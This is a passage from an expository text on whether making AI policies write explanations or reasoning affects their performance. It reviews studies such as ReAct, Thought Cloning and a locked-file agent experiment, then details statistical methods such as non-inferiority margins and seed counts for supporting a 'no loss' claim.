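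In HEX-RL, the policy never receives the explanations the system writes. Tec and colleagues' Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning instead makes language an intermediate step in the decision and tries to keep the return high by learning which words to use.

As described earlier, a language model proposes candidate rules, a separate network chooses one, and the language model acts with that rule in its input before it writes an explanation. If p_k is the probability of choosing rule k, the probability of action a in state s is

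π(a | s) = Σ_k p_k × π_LM(a | s, rule k),

where π_LM is the language model's own choice given the rule. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the p_k, so training cannot make the language model worse at anything, but it also cannot get more out of the system than the proposed rules allow.

Proposing several rules eases that limit. Suppose each proposal has a 30 per cent chance of being a good rule, independently of the others. Five proposals then include at least one good rule with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, compared with 0.3 for a system that follows the first rule it writes. Real proposals from one model will resemble each other, so the advantage is probably smaller, and the network still has to learn which rule is good.

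The selection network also receives the explanation bonus, which made little difference to the task reward on heat warnings. We would expect this if the candidates often included several rules of similar value. The bonus could then favour the clearest of them with little loss of task reward, much as someone might pick a readable model from a Rashomon set.

The drop in explanation scores without the bonus is less informative by itself, because the bonus trained the network to do well on the same questions that produce those scores. A survey of 40 people gives some independent support, since respondents also favoured the system's explanations. The evidence on reward is thinner, because Tec and colleagues used three independent training runs and the ablation removed only the bonus. Both versions still wrote rules and acted on them, so the result doesn't show whether the rules themselves reduce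 reward.

PPO, which writes no text, overtook the rule-writing system on only two of the three tasks, and only when trained for 100,000 steps instead of 2,000. It stayed behind on heat warnings, which standard algorithms had also struggled with in Considine and colleagues' work, so the rule-writing system's lead there may be partly because PPO handles that task badly. The result at 2,000 steps may matter more to a hospital that can't collect 100,000 decisions before it needs a working system.

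### Separate weights for the explanation

Designers can separate the explanation from the decision, so that they don't need to find a rule that is both clear and effective. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes such a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One module proposes treatments, a selector ranks them using a model of patients' outcomes, and another module writes the rationale.

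The proposal and rationale modules have separate weights and learn from different examples, so training the system to write rationales cannot change which treatments it proposes. Explanation therefore does not reduce performance here, or in any system with a separate explainer that the policy neither reads nor waits for, and no experiment is needed to establish this.

Rudin's objection applies in full to this design. The rationale module learns from patient histories and the treatments clinicians gave, each paired with a suitable rationale. The selector ranks treatments by their predicted outcomes. If it ranks a drug first because of some pattern in those predictions, the module may still give a clinician's usual reason for prescribing it.

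## The view that writing reasons improves decisions

Keeping explanations separate from decisions stops them from hurting performance, but also from improving it. Some researchers think that writing before acting helps a model because the text gives it somewhere to keep intermediate results and more computation for reaching a decision. They therefore expect a policy that writes first to often outperform one that answers at once.

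### What writing adds to a transformer

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once, using the previous layer's results. If each layer performs one step of a calculation, a 40-layer model can take only 40 steps in a row in one pass. When the model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input for the next pass, which starts again from the first layer. Each written token can therefore make the chain of steps longer.

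Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 1. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap produces 2, 5, 5, 1. Each position depends only on the previous one and one swap, so even a shallow network can work it out. A model that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, but n swaps need about log₂ n rounds. A long enough list therefore needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can carry out.

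Li, Liu and colleagues prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that written steps remove this limit. Their proof that answer-only transformers cannot do the same relies on a widely held conjecture that there is no fixed-depth shortcut for combining rearrangements of five objects. They also trained small transformers to combine lists of such rearrangements. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models that wrote out the intermediate results did well with few layers.

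Some state tracking is easier. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gives a two-state switch as one of the simplest cases. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so a network only has to determine whether the number of flips is odd or even. Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough for that.

This argument weakens the claim that requiring a justification can never raise the best achievable return. That claim compared policies available to a single system, but letting a transformer write gives it policies it did not have before. Let M₀ be the highest return available to a transformer that acts at once, and M_T the highest available if it may write T tokens first. The transformer can always ignore what it wrote, so M_T ≥ M₀ as long as the delay does no harm. Requiring the text to be an acceptable justification may reduce the highest return below M_T,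 but it can still be above M₀.

The benefit depends on how much the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, for an input of length n, writing a number of steps proportional to log n adds little, and they know of no concrete problem that so few steps would help solve. With steps proportional to n, a slightly modified transformer can track any system that moves among a fixed set of states, such as the cups. With polynomially many steps, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

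A one-sentence justification is at the bottom of this scale, and "2, 5, 5, 1" is not a justification at all, so the argument supports letting a model write out its working more than asking it for reasons that someone will read. The argument also concerns what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find. On some tasks, language models choose worse after writing their reasoning. Many decisions also don't need the extra steps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer can look back over its whole input and often retrieve what it needs, while writing out every small change of state can waste computation. The heat-warning policy already receives the number of remaining alerts each day, so it doesn't need to keep count.

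### ReAct

Writing reasons should help more when an agent has to search for things and remember what it has done. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) tested this by prompting a large language model, PaLM-540B, with examples of people completing tasks, with their thoughts written between their actions. The comparison condition, Act, used the same examples with the thoughts deleted. ReAct is an explain-then-act arrangement, and the model's weights were the same in both conditions.

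One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a typical goal is to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. The agent may have to search more than 50 places. Over 134 games, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71 per cent of the time and the worst 48 per cent, while the best Act prompt succeeded 45 per cent of the time. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product for 40.0 per cent of 500 requests, compared with 30.1 per cent for Act. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of the situation or failed to divide the goal into smaller ones, as we would expect if the written thoughts served as working memory.

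The advantage was only about two percentage points on two tests that involved looking up facts in Wikipedia. On one of those tests, smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of the three alternatives, including Act. After further training on 3,000 successful examples, ReAct became the best of the four methods for these models, so writing thoughts lowered their performance only before that training.

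Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that the content of the thoughts explained ReAct's success. They changed the thoughts in the ALFWorld examples and measured how often four newer models succeeded:

| Thoughts in the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
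| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All before the first action | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Steps in reverse order | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30% | 50% |
| Placebo with no task information | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |

The three GPT models did about as well with a placebo as with real thoughts, or better. Their success depended far more on how similar the examples were to the task. When both examples came from a different type of household task, no model succeeded more than 6.6 per cent of the time. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples, not reasoning.

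This is good evidence against crediting ReAct with a general ability to plan. It doesn't overturn the comparison with Act, because none of these conditions simply removed the thoughts. The placebo also cut Claude Opus's success rate almost in half, although Opus was tested on only 60 games, so the content of the thoughts may have mattered for the model that was best at the original task.

### "Tell me why!"

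A policy might also benefit from learning to explain, even if it writes nothing when it acts. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested this with agents trained by reinforcement learning on images. Each agent entered a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, which might be the only green object or the only large one.

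During training, the environment supplied sentences describing the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent and, after a choice, explaining why that choice was right or wrong. The agent learned to predict these sentences as an extra output but never received them as input, and the final tests didn't require them. Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90 per cent of the time in both a flat world and a three-dimensional one. Without explanations, agents learned part of the task in the flat world and did little better than chance in the three-dimensional one.

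Another experiment shows how the text changed what the agents learned. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could earn the reward by using any one of these features. In the test, each feature had a different odd one out. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. If the training sentences mentioned only shape or only texture, agents chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time, although the rewards had been the same. Since the agents didn't read the sentences, this effect must have come through the weights that explanation and action shared.

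Predicting other information did not work as well. Predicting sentences about unrelated rooms gave no benefit, and neither did supplying the explanations as input. Learning to reconstruct the whole image, which contains more information than a sentence, was not a substitute either. Lampinen and colleagues think that non-language predictions could probably have the same effect if they captured the right features. They report that in later work, abstractions from image-captioning systems improved how agents explore, which could reduce the need for purpose-made explanations.

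### Thought Cloning

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained agents to write their thoughts before acting (explain-then-act) by imitating demonstrations of both thoughts and actions. The agents worked in BabyAI, a grid of rooms with missions such as putting a key next to the blue ball, and could see only the 49 squares in front of them. A hand-coded program that solves these missions supplied a million demonstrations, and the researchers translated its internal plans into sentences such as "open red door to explore".

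At each step, one part of the network writes a thought and another chooses an action given that thought. Training minimizes

−α log p(thought) − log p(action | thought),

with α = 2, so errors in the thoughts count twice as much as errors in the actions. Over five training runs, the agents learned faster than ordinary imitators that copied only the actions, and they were still ahead at the end. Their lead grew on missions that were longer or more complicated than those in training.

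Compared with the Thought Cloning agents, the ordinary imitators had a smaller network, a lower learning rate and a different batch size, any of which might have hurt their performance. A better comparison is a variant that didn't learn to imitate thoughts but had the same training settings and nearly the same architecture. It also did substantially worse, as did ordinary imitators with as many parameters as the Thought Cloning agents and twice as many demonstrations.

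Acting on written thoughts can also make an agent persist in a mistake. An early version, trained only with correct thoughts, sometimes wrote a wrong one in testing and could then pursue the same mistaken plan until it ran out of time. Hu and Clune noticed this by reading the thoughts and fixed it by gradually making the agent rely on its own thoughts during training. When they gave the finished agent correct thoughts from the solver, it was nearly perfect even on the hardest missions, so most of its remaining failures came from writing wrong thoughts. Robotics researchers have since tried a similar approach, called embodied chain of thought.

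### The locked-file study

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested writing at the moment of decision more directly in *Computation, Not Memory*. They used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, language models that can each reason before giving a command or give it immediately, using the same weights.

Each model managed three log files and a report. It had to move every unlocked log into an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. The opening message listed which files were locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggled the lock on a random file and reported which file, but not its new state. All messages and commands stayed in the prompt, so the model always had enough information to work out which files were locked. An episode lasted at most eight turns.

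The researchers also varied whether the reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the prompt. The violation rate in this table is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that were aimed at a locked one:

| Model | Reasoning | Violation rate | Fully successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 22.8% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | Each turn, then deleted | 1.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | Each turn, and kept | 1.4% | 76% |
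| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 15.2% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Each turn, then deleted | 4.8% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Each turn, and kept | 3.4% | 65% |

Reasoning at each turn and then deleting the reasoning raised the success rate by 32 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 18 for Qwen3.5-9B. The models also committed fewer violations when they reasoned, and they archived more files, so the drop in violations did not come from doing less. Most of the reduction came from fresh reasoning. Keeping the old reasoning added little, though in episodes of sixteen turns it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

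#### When a lock changed

Old reasoning can make decisions worse when it goes out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 decisions for each model at which an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked. They then announced a switch that locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes.

They also tested switches that unlocked a file, and scored how far the models' moves changed in the right direction after an announcement. A score of 1 means always responding correctly, and 0 means no overall response. With the notes in the prompt, fresh reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. Even with fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file's lock had switched earlier, and the model seems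 to have confused the two announcements. Numbering the announcements halved these errors in a repeat of the test.

#### Whether the words mattered

To see whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the researchers took 400 saved decisions per model and changed the text that came just before the command. These are the resulting violation rates:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
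|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because the models attempted few moves in these tests. For example, Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 21 in 43 attempts to 3 in 52. But the gap between the models' own reasoning and everything else is large.

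Another test used two histories that differed only in whether one file began locked. Neither model moved the locked file after reasoning it had written for the locked version. When given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The reasoning therefore influenced the action, whether or not it improved the decision. When the file's lock status also changed before the decision, swapping the reasoning still changed Qwen3-8B's actions but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B's.

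These results support the view that writing helps, but the argument about the cups doesn't explain them well. A lock is a two-state switch, which a transformer can track without written steps, and most of Qwen3-8B's violations without reasoning didn't involve tracking. Of its 112 violations on log files, 106 concerned a file that hadn't switched since the prompt last described it as locked. The model broke the rule even though the prompt contained the relevant fact, which also fits the limited benefit of the correct table. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that reasoning helps the model both update the facts and connect them to the commands the task allows.

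Both models come from one developer. Neither had trained on this task, so an answer-only policy that had might do much better. The text is also much longer than an ordinary justification. When its earlier reasoning was deleted, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters per turn, or several pages for each command.

### Text, data or computation?

A sceptic can object that these experiments change more than whether the model writes text. In "Tell me why!" and Thought Cloning, the explanations came from programs that already knew how to do the task, so the explaining agents had better training data. In ReAct and the locked-file study, the models that wrote also used more computation per action. An answer-only policy with the same information and computation might do just as well.

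The best reply to the point about data is a control that Li and colleagues call "hint". It compares two models trained on the same labels, which in the cups example are the intermediate positions 2, 5, 5, 1. One model writes the positions out before answering. The other learns to predict each position as it reads the corresponding swap, but its predictions never become part of its input. On rearrangements of five objects, the hint model stayed close to guessing, while the model that wrote out the steps solved the task. On sums that a network can calculate in parallel, shallow hint models did well unless the list was long. Better data was enough for the easier problem at moderate lengths, but the harder problem required writing out the steps.

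Defenders of writing can accept that the benefit comes from added computation, since that is how they think text helps. But adding computation is not enough by itself. A wider network does more calculations in parallel but no more in sequence, and Li and colleagues found that answer-only models needed many layers to solve the harder problems, if they could solve them at all. Dots also add computation, but they are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't pass a result on to the next step. They didn't help in the locked-file study, although those models had not been trained to use them. Anyone who pays for the computation should still count it, because a gain at equal training steps can become a loss at equal compute, as in the earlier heat-warning example.

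This reply does not apply to "Tell me why!", where the agents wrote nothing before acting and the gain had to come from the training signal. Hu and Clune answer the objection about data differently, arguing that their method is meant to learn from people's spoken thoughts, which other methods ignore. Their argument is reasonable where recordings of people talking through a task already exist, but less persuasive if someone has to write the explanations specially, because the same effort might have produced more demonstrations or a better reward.

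## What a test must show before "no loss" can be claimed

When a policy that writes justifications scores about as well as one that writes nothing, researchers often report no significant difference. That is a much weaker claim than no loss. A standard significance test assumes that both policies have the same expected return and calculates a p-value, the probability under that assumption of a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a gap is significant if p is below 0.05. A higher p-value may mean that there is no gap, or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

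Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two variants of an algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained each variant with five seeds, meaning five independent training runs, each started from different random numbers. The average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, but p was 0.1. They calculated that an experiment of this size would miss a true gap that large about half the time. With ten seeds per variant, the gap was slightly wider and p fell to 0.0037. Someone who stopped at five seeds could have reported no significant difference between two variants whose average returns differed by about 40 per cent.

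Small experiments can also show differences that aren't real. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so the example shows that a false difference can occur, but not how often. Colas and colleagues estimated the rate by repeatedly drawing pairs of groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, found a false difference slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. A test based on resampling the runs did so about 10 per cent of the time.

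An ordinary significance test gives researchers who hope to report no loss an incentive to run fewer seeds, because a real loss is then harder to detect. A small experiment should normally fail a sound test of "no loss".

### Comparing like with like

The two policies being compared must differ only in their justifications, because statistics can't correct for other differences. They often differ in tuning, since researchers spend months adjusting their own method and much less time on the one they compare it with. Patterson and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN, a standard algorithm, on LunarLander with settings tuned for another task. It looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm until they retuned it. They recommend trying at least the same number of settings for every method. A badly tuned answer-only policy is especially harmful to a claim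 of "no loss", because it can hide performance lost to writing justifications.

Researchers must also measure both policies the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a game-playing method, CURL, that seemed better than an older one, DER. CURL's published score was based on the best results, not the results at the end of training. Under the same protocol, DER scored far higher than CURL.

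With language models, the result of a comparison can also depend on generation settings. *What Broke & Why* (Luv Verma, 2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, reports a trained model that beat its starting model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable next token, but trailed it by 23.6 points when both had thinking mode switched on. A limit on output length can also distort the result. If a limit that suits an answer-only policy cuts off an explain-then-act policy before it names an action, the evaluation counts a formatting problem as a bad decision.

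### Seeds, episodes and questions

A trained policy can play thousands of test episodes cheaply, but they all come from one training run. Suppose there are n seeds and each resulting policy plays m separate test episodes. The standard error of the average, which measures how much it would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment, is

SE = √[(σ_seed² + σ_episode² / m) / n],

where σ_seed is the spread (standard deviation) between trained policies and σ_episode is the spread between episodes of one policy. More episodes shrink only the second term.

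If three seeds have true success rates that vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation (σ_seed) of 5 percentage points, and each is tested on 1,000 episodes, the standard error of their mean success rate is about 3.0 points. Treating all 3,000 episodes as independent would give 0.9 points, making the result look more than three times as precise as it is. The spread between saved versions of a policy within one run cannot be used to estimate σ_seed, because those versions share a starting point and most of their training.

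σ_seed cannot be estimated from a single seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a one-seed result "an anecdote". Luv Verma claimed from one seed that training with 4-bit numbers caused no loss of quality compared with 16-bit numbers, but later retracted it because it did not hold up against the number of seeds such a claim requires.

Some studies of justifications involve no training. The ReAct experiments and the locked-file study prompted finished models, so there was no training run to repeat. The unit is then the task or question, and the result applies only to the model tested. For a success rate p measured on m questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

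1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / m].

When a success rate is near 50%, its 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points for 36 questions, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. ReAct's gain over 500 WebShop requests was 9.9 points. The margin on that gain is about 6 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it.

These margins cover only the error from sampling questions. Luv Verma evaluated one trained search model twice, with 500 questions per data set each time, and got averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. The book does not explain the difference. Something in the procedure probably changed between the two evaluations, and a margin calculated from the number of questions would not account for that.

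### Pairing the runs

Part of the variation between runs has nothing to do with justifications. One heat-warning policy may face a mild summer in testing while another faces a severe one. Researchers can remove this variation by giving both policies the same summers and analysing the difference within each pair. If both arms of the comparison have spread σ and their paired results have correlation ρ, the spread of the differences is

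σ_D = σ × √[2(1 − ρ)].

For σ = 5, this is 7.1 points when ρ = 0 and 3.2 points when ρ = 0.8.

Using the same seed for both programs may not give them the same environments. Patterson and colleagues point out that two networks of different sizes draw different quantities of random numbers when they start, so if they share a random-number generator with the environment, their environments then differ. Writing a justification causes the same problem if the model draws random numbers to choose its words. Giving the environment its own generator solves this.

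Even so, the correlation of 0.8 is an assumption that a pilot should check. If most of the variation comes from which actions and sentences each policy happened to try during training, matching the summers will help only a little.

Pairing also helps when a finished model answers the same questions with and without reasons. Suppose each version gets about half of 500 questions right, but 35 are solved only by the answer-only version and 25 only by the explaining version. The explaining version then scores 10/500, or 2 points, lower, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Ignoring the pairing would roughly double the standard error, to about 3.2 points. McNemar's test uses the 60 disagreements to test whether the two success rates differ.

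### An interval and a margin

Researchers should report an interval for the explanation cost itself, because readers can't work out its uncertainty by looking at whether two separate error bars overlap. For n pairs of runs with average difference C̄ and spread s_D, the interval is

C̄ ± t × s_D / √n,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n unpaired seeds per arm with a common spread s, it is

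C̄ ± t × s × √(2/n),

with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. The multiplier t is larger in small experiments because they give a poor estimate of the spread.

Suppose two policies have the same average success rate over three unpaired seeds each, and the spread between seeds is 5 points, about what Luv Verma measured. The standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/3) ≈ 4.1 points. With t = 2.13, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −8.7 to +8.7 points, so the data are compatible with a large loss, a large gain or no difference.

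To decide whether an interval supports "no loss", researchers need a non-inferiority margin δ, the largest loss that would still count as no meaningful loss. They then test

H₀: C ≥ δ against H₁: C < δ.

This reverses the burden of proof. The starting assumption is now that the loss is at least δ, and the researchers need evidence against it. They can claim non-inferiority if

(δ − C̄) / SE > t,

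which is the same as requiring the upper end of the interval to lie below δ.

An explaining policy that performs better also counts as non-inferior, so a claim that justifications leave performance unchanged requires evidence of equivalence, meaning that C lies between −δ and +δ. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against a loss and the other against a gain of δ or more. If each uses a 5 per cent error rate, both succeed exactly when the 90 per cent interval for C lies between −δ and +δ. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses this rule for equivalence but a stricter 2.5 per cent error rate for non-inferiority, which requires the upper end of the 95 per cent interval to be below δ. The calculations here use 5 per cent unless stated otherwise.

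With a margin of 2 points, possible 90 per cent intervals for the explanation cost would have these meanings:

| Interval for the cost | What the researchers can conclude |
|---|---|
| −8.7 to 8.7 | Very little |
| −1.5 to 1.2 | The policies are equivalent |
| −4.0 to 1.0 | Explaining is non-inferior and may be better |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | Explaining causes a loss smaller than the margin |
| 1.0 to 6.0 | Explaining causes a loss that may exceed the margin |

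In the fourth case, an ordinary test would find a significant loss, and the non-inferiority test would also succeed. Both results can hold because a loss can be real but too small to matter.

#### Choosing the margin

Researchers must fix the margin δ before seeing the results, since almost any experiment can support "no loss" if the margin is large enough. They should base δ on how a loss would affect people. A health department might accept one extra hospitalization per season, but not fifty, in return for being able to defend its heat warnings.

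Equivalence tests come from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it to nearly the same extent as the original. They also suit models that explain their decisions. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends a non-inferiority test when a new model has advantages that its accuracy doesn't capture, such as being easier to interpret.

Some recent machine-learning work follows this practice. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a one-sided Welch test and a preset margin to judge whether a classifier will remain accurate enough on new data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), which covers both readable models and large pretrained ones, uses a margin of 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking of patients. It chose this margin partly because it was about as large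 as the spread between seeds. That reason is weak by itself, because a noisier training method would then get a wider margin.

That study ran its main tests on one split of the data. It reported results across five paired seeds without testing them, describing five as too few for a meaningful test. According to *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), machine-learning researchers who use two one-sided tests typically apply them to individual items or annotations, without accounting for variation between training runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns engineers that a non-significant p-value is not evidence of equivalence.

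### How many seeds it takes

Researchers can estimate the number of seeds they need before they start. For a non-inferiority test with unpaired arms, the number per arm is approximately

n = 2σ² × (z_α + z_β)² / (δ − C)²,

where C is the true explanation cost. The constant z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided error rate of 5 per cent, and z_β is 0.842 for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of success if C has the assumed value. For paired runs, the right-hand side is multiplied by 1 − ρ and gives the number of pairs.

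With σ = 5, δ = 2 and no true loss,

n = 2 × 25 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 2² ≈ 77.3,

so the researchers need 78 seeds per arm. If paired results have a correlation of 0.8, about 16 pairs are enough, or 17 after allowing for having to estimate the spread. The requirements for other claims follow from similar calculations:

| Claim | Unpaired seeds per arm | Pairs if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss is below 2 points; true loss is 0 | 78 | 16 |
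| Same claim with a 2.5% error rate | 99 | 20 |
| Difference is below 2 points either way; true difference is 0 | 108 | 22 |
| Loss is below 2 points; true loss is 1 | 310 | 62 |

As the last row shows, the test needs many more seeds if explaining causes a small but real loss, because halving the distance between the true loss and the margin quadruples the number required. If explaining instead improves performance by 1 point, 35 unpaired seeds per arm are enough to show that it doesn't cause a 2-point loss.

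With only three seeds per arm and the same spread, the explaining policy would have to score 6.7 points higher than the answer-only policy to rule out a 2-point loss. An experiment of that size can hardly ever show "no loss", even when explaining causes no loss.

The estimate of σ is uncertain. Colas and colleagues give an example in which 17 seeds per arm are necessary, but a five-seed pilot that underestimated the spread by 40 per cent would suggest only seven. They recommend at least 20 seeds in the pilot and more in the main experiment than the formula requires. This is hard when each run takes a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that even five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

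Reducing σ, the seed-to-seed spread, can be more efficient than adding seeds, because the number of seeds needed grows with σ². In Luv Verma's experiments, the 4-bit training method had about a third of the spread of the 16-bit method, which reduced the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 6. The results for the 4-bit method had not supported a claim of equal quality, so a low spread makes a result easier to measure but does not improve it.

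### Several tasks at once

Testing more tasks raises the chance of a false "no loss" result. Suppose justifications cause a loss exactly equal to the non-inferiority margin δ on each of nine tasks, and researchers run a separate non-inferiority test on each at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false "no loss" result is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent, and a paper could then highlight that task.

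The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, giving 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056 per task. In the earlier example, this raises the number of unpaired seeds needed per arm from 78 to 143 for each task. Holm's correction is a little less demanding because it applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest p-value. It then relaxes the threshold for each larger p-value in turn, stopping at the first test that fails.

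Correcting for multiple comparisons makes "no loss" harder to claim in a non-inferiority test. In an ordinary test for a difference, the same correction makes a real loss harder to detect, so researchers who treat a non-significant result as evidence of no loss are more likely to miss one.

Researchers don't need to correct for multiple testing if they claim "no loss" only when every task passes. But with nine independent tests at 80 per cent power, all nine pass only about 13 per cent of the time, even if justifications have no effect on any task.

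Researchers can instead test the average performance loss over all tasks, with weights they fixed beforehand. This takes only one test, but an average of zero could combine a 10-point gain on one task with a 10-point loss on another. A hospital that uses the system only for the second task would see the full 10-point loss.

### Failed runs and interquartile means

The calculations so far assume that scores are roughly bell-shaped. But training runs sometimes fail completely, and a small experiment may contain no failures. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of DQN runs did very badly in a simple navigation task called PuddleWorld. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60 per cent chance of including no such failure. The average then looks too high and the spread too small, so the interval is centred too high and is too narrow.

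A bootstrap interval doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. Researchers draw n scores at random from the n they have, allowing repeats, and compute the average. They repeat this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the averages. But resampling can't account for failures missing from the original scores, and three scores can produce only ten different combinations.

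Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 seeds, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found it reliable with as few as ten. They probably differ because Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms on a single task, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated one algorithm's overall score on 26 Atari games. Agarwal and colleagues resampled the runs within each game, so ten runs per game gave them 260 scores. With only three runs per game, they found that the intervals were too narrow.

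Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They trained five algorithms 100 times on every game and found that the median score across games, the usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. The interquartile mean was considerably more stable, and one unusually high score has little effect on it.

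The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs, can still hide a loss caused by writing explanations. Suppose an answer-only policy always scores 60, while an explaining policy scores 60 in 95 per cent of runs and 0 in the rest, where it learns to write useless text. The explaining policy's average is 57, a loss of 3 points, but its interquartile mean is normally still 60. Even seeing one such failure with 95 per cent probability would take 59 runs. Patterson and colleagues think the interquartile mean makes most sense for combining scores across tasks when some are trivial and others nearly impossible, and they warn against using it to discard inconvenient runs.

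### HEX-RL's "no loss"

Peng and colleagues concluded that HEX-RL, an agent that plays text-adventure games, lost no performance, but they did not specify how large a drop would count as a loss. They call its lead over Q*BERT in one game significant, yet the p-values they report are for people's ratings of the explanations, not for game scores.

HEX-RL's average completion was 2.6 points below Q*BERT's 30.8 per cent. Peng and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.03 for each system without stating the unit. The most natural reading is that it is a fraction, so that 0.03 means 3 percentage points, and that it describes the spread between the five training runs. In that case,

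SE = 3 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.9 points,

and, with t = 2.31, the 95 per cent interval for the cost is

2.6 ± 4.4, or −1.8 to +7.0 points.

HEX-RL may therefore be slightly better than Q*BERT, or it may perform more than a fifth worse. The difference is not statistically significant, but these data would support non-inferiority only if the accepted margin of loss were above 7 points, or above 6.1 points with a 5 per cent error rate. If there were no true loss and results varied this much between runs, ruling out a 2-point loss would take about 28 runs per system.

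If 0.03 meant 0.03 percentage points, the interval would run from about 2.56 to 2.64 points, and HEX-RL would certainly be worse. That reading is hard to believe for reinforcement learning with five runs, but neither reading supports "no loss".

The scores for individual games allow a check that doesn't depend on the unit. Treating each game's difference in completion as one data point gives an average loss of 2.6 points across the nine games, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to +6.4. This interval describes how the comparison might turn out on other games of the same kind. It is only a rough guide, because the distribution of the differences is far from bell-shaped. HEX-RL lost 14 points in Library and 7.6 in Pentari, while most of the other differences were close to zero. Leaving out the two largest and two smallest differences reduces the average loss to 0.6 points, but only by excluding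 the games where the loss was largest.

### What three seeds allow for Rule-Bottleneck RL

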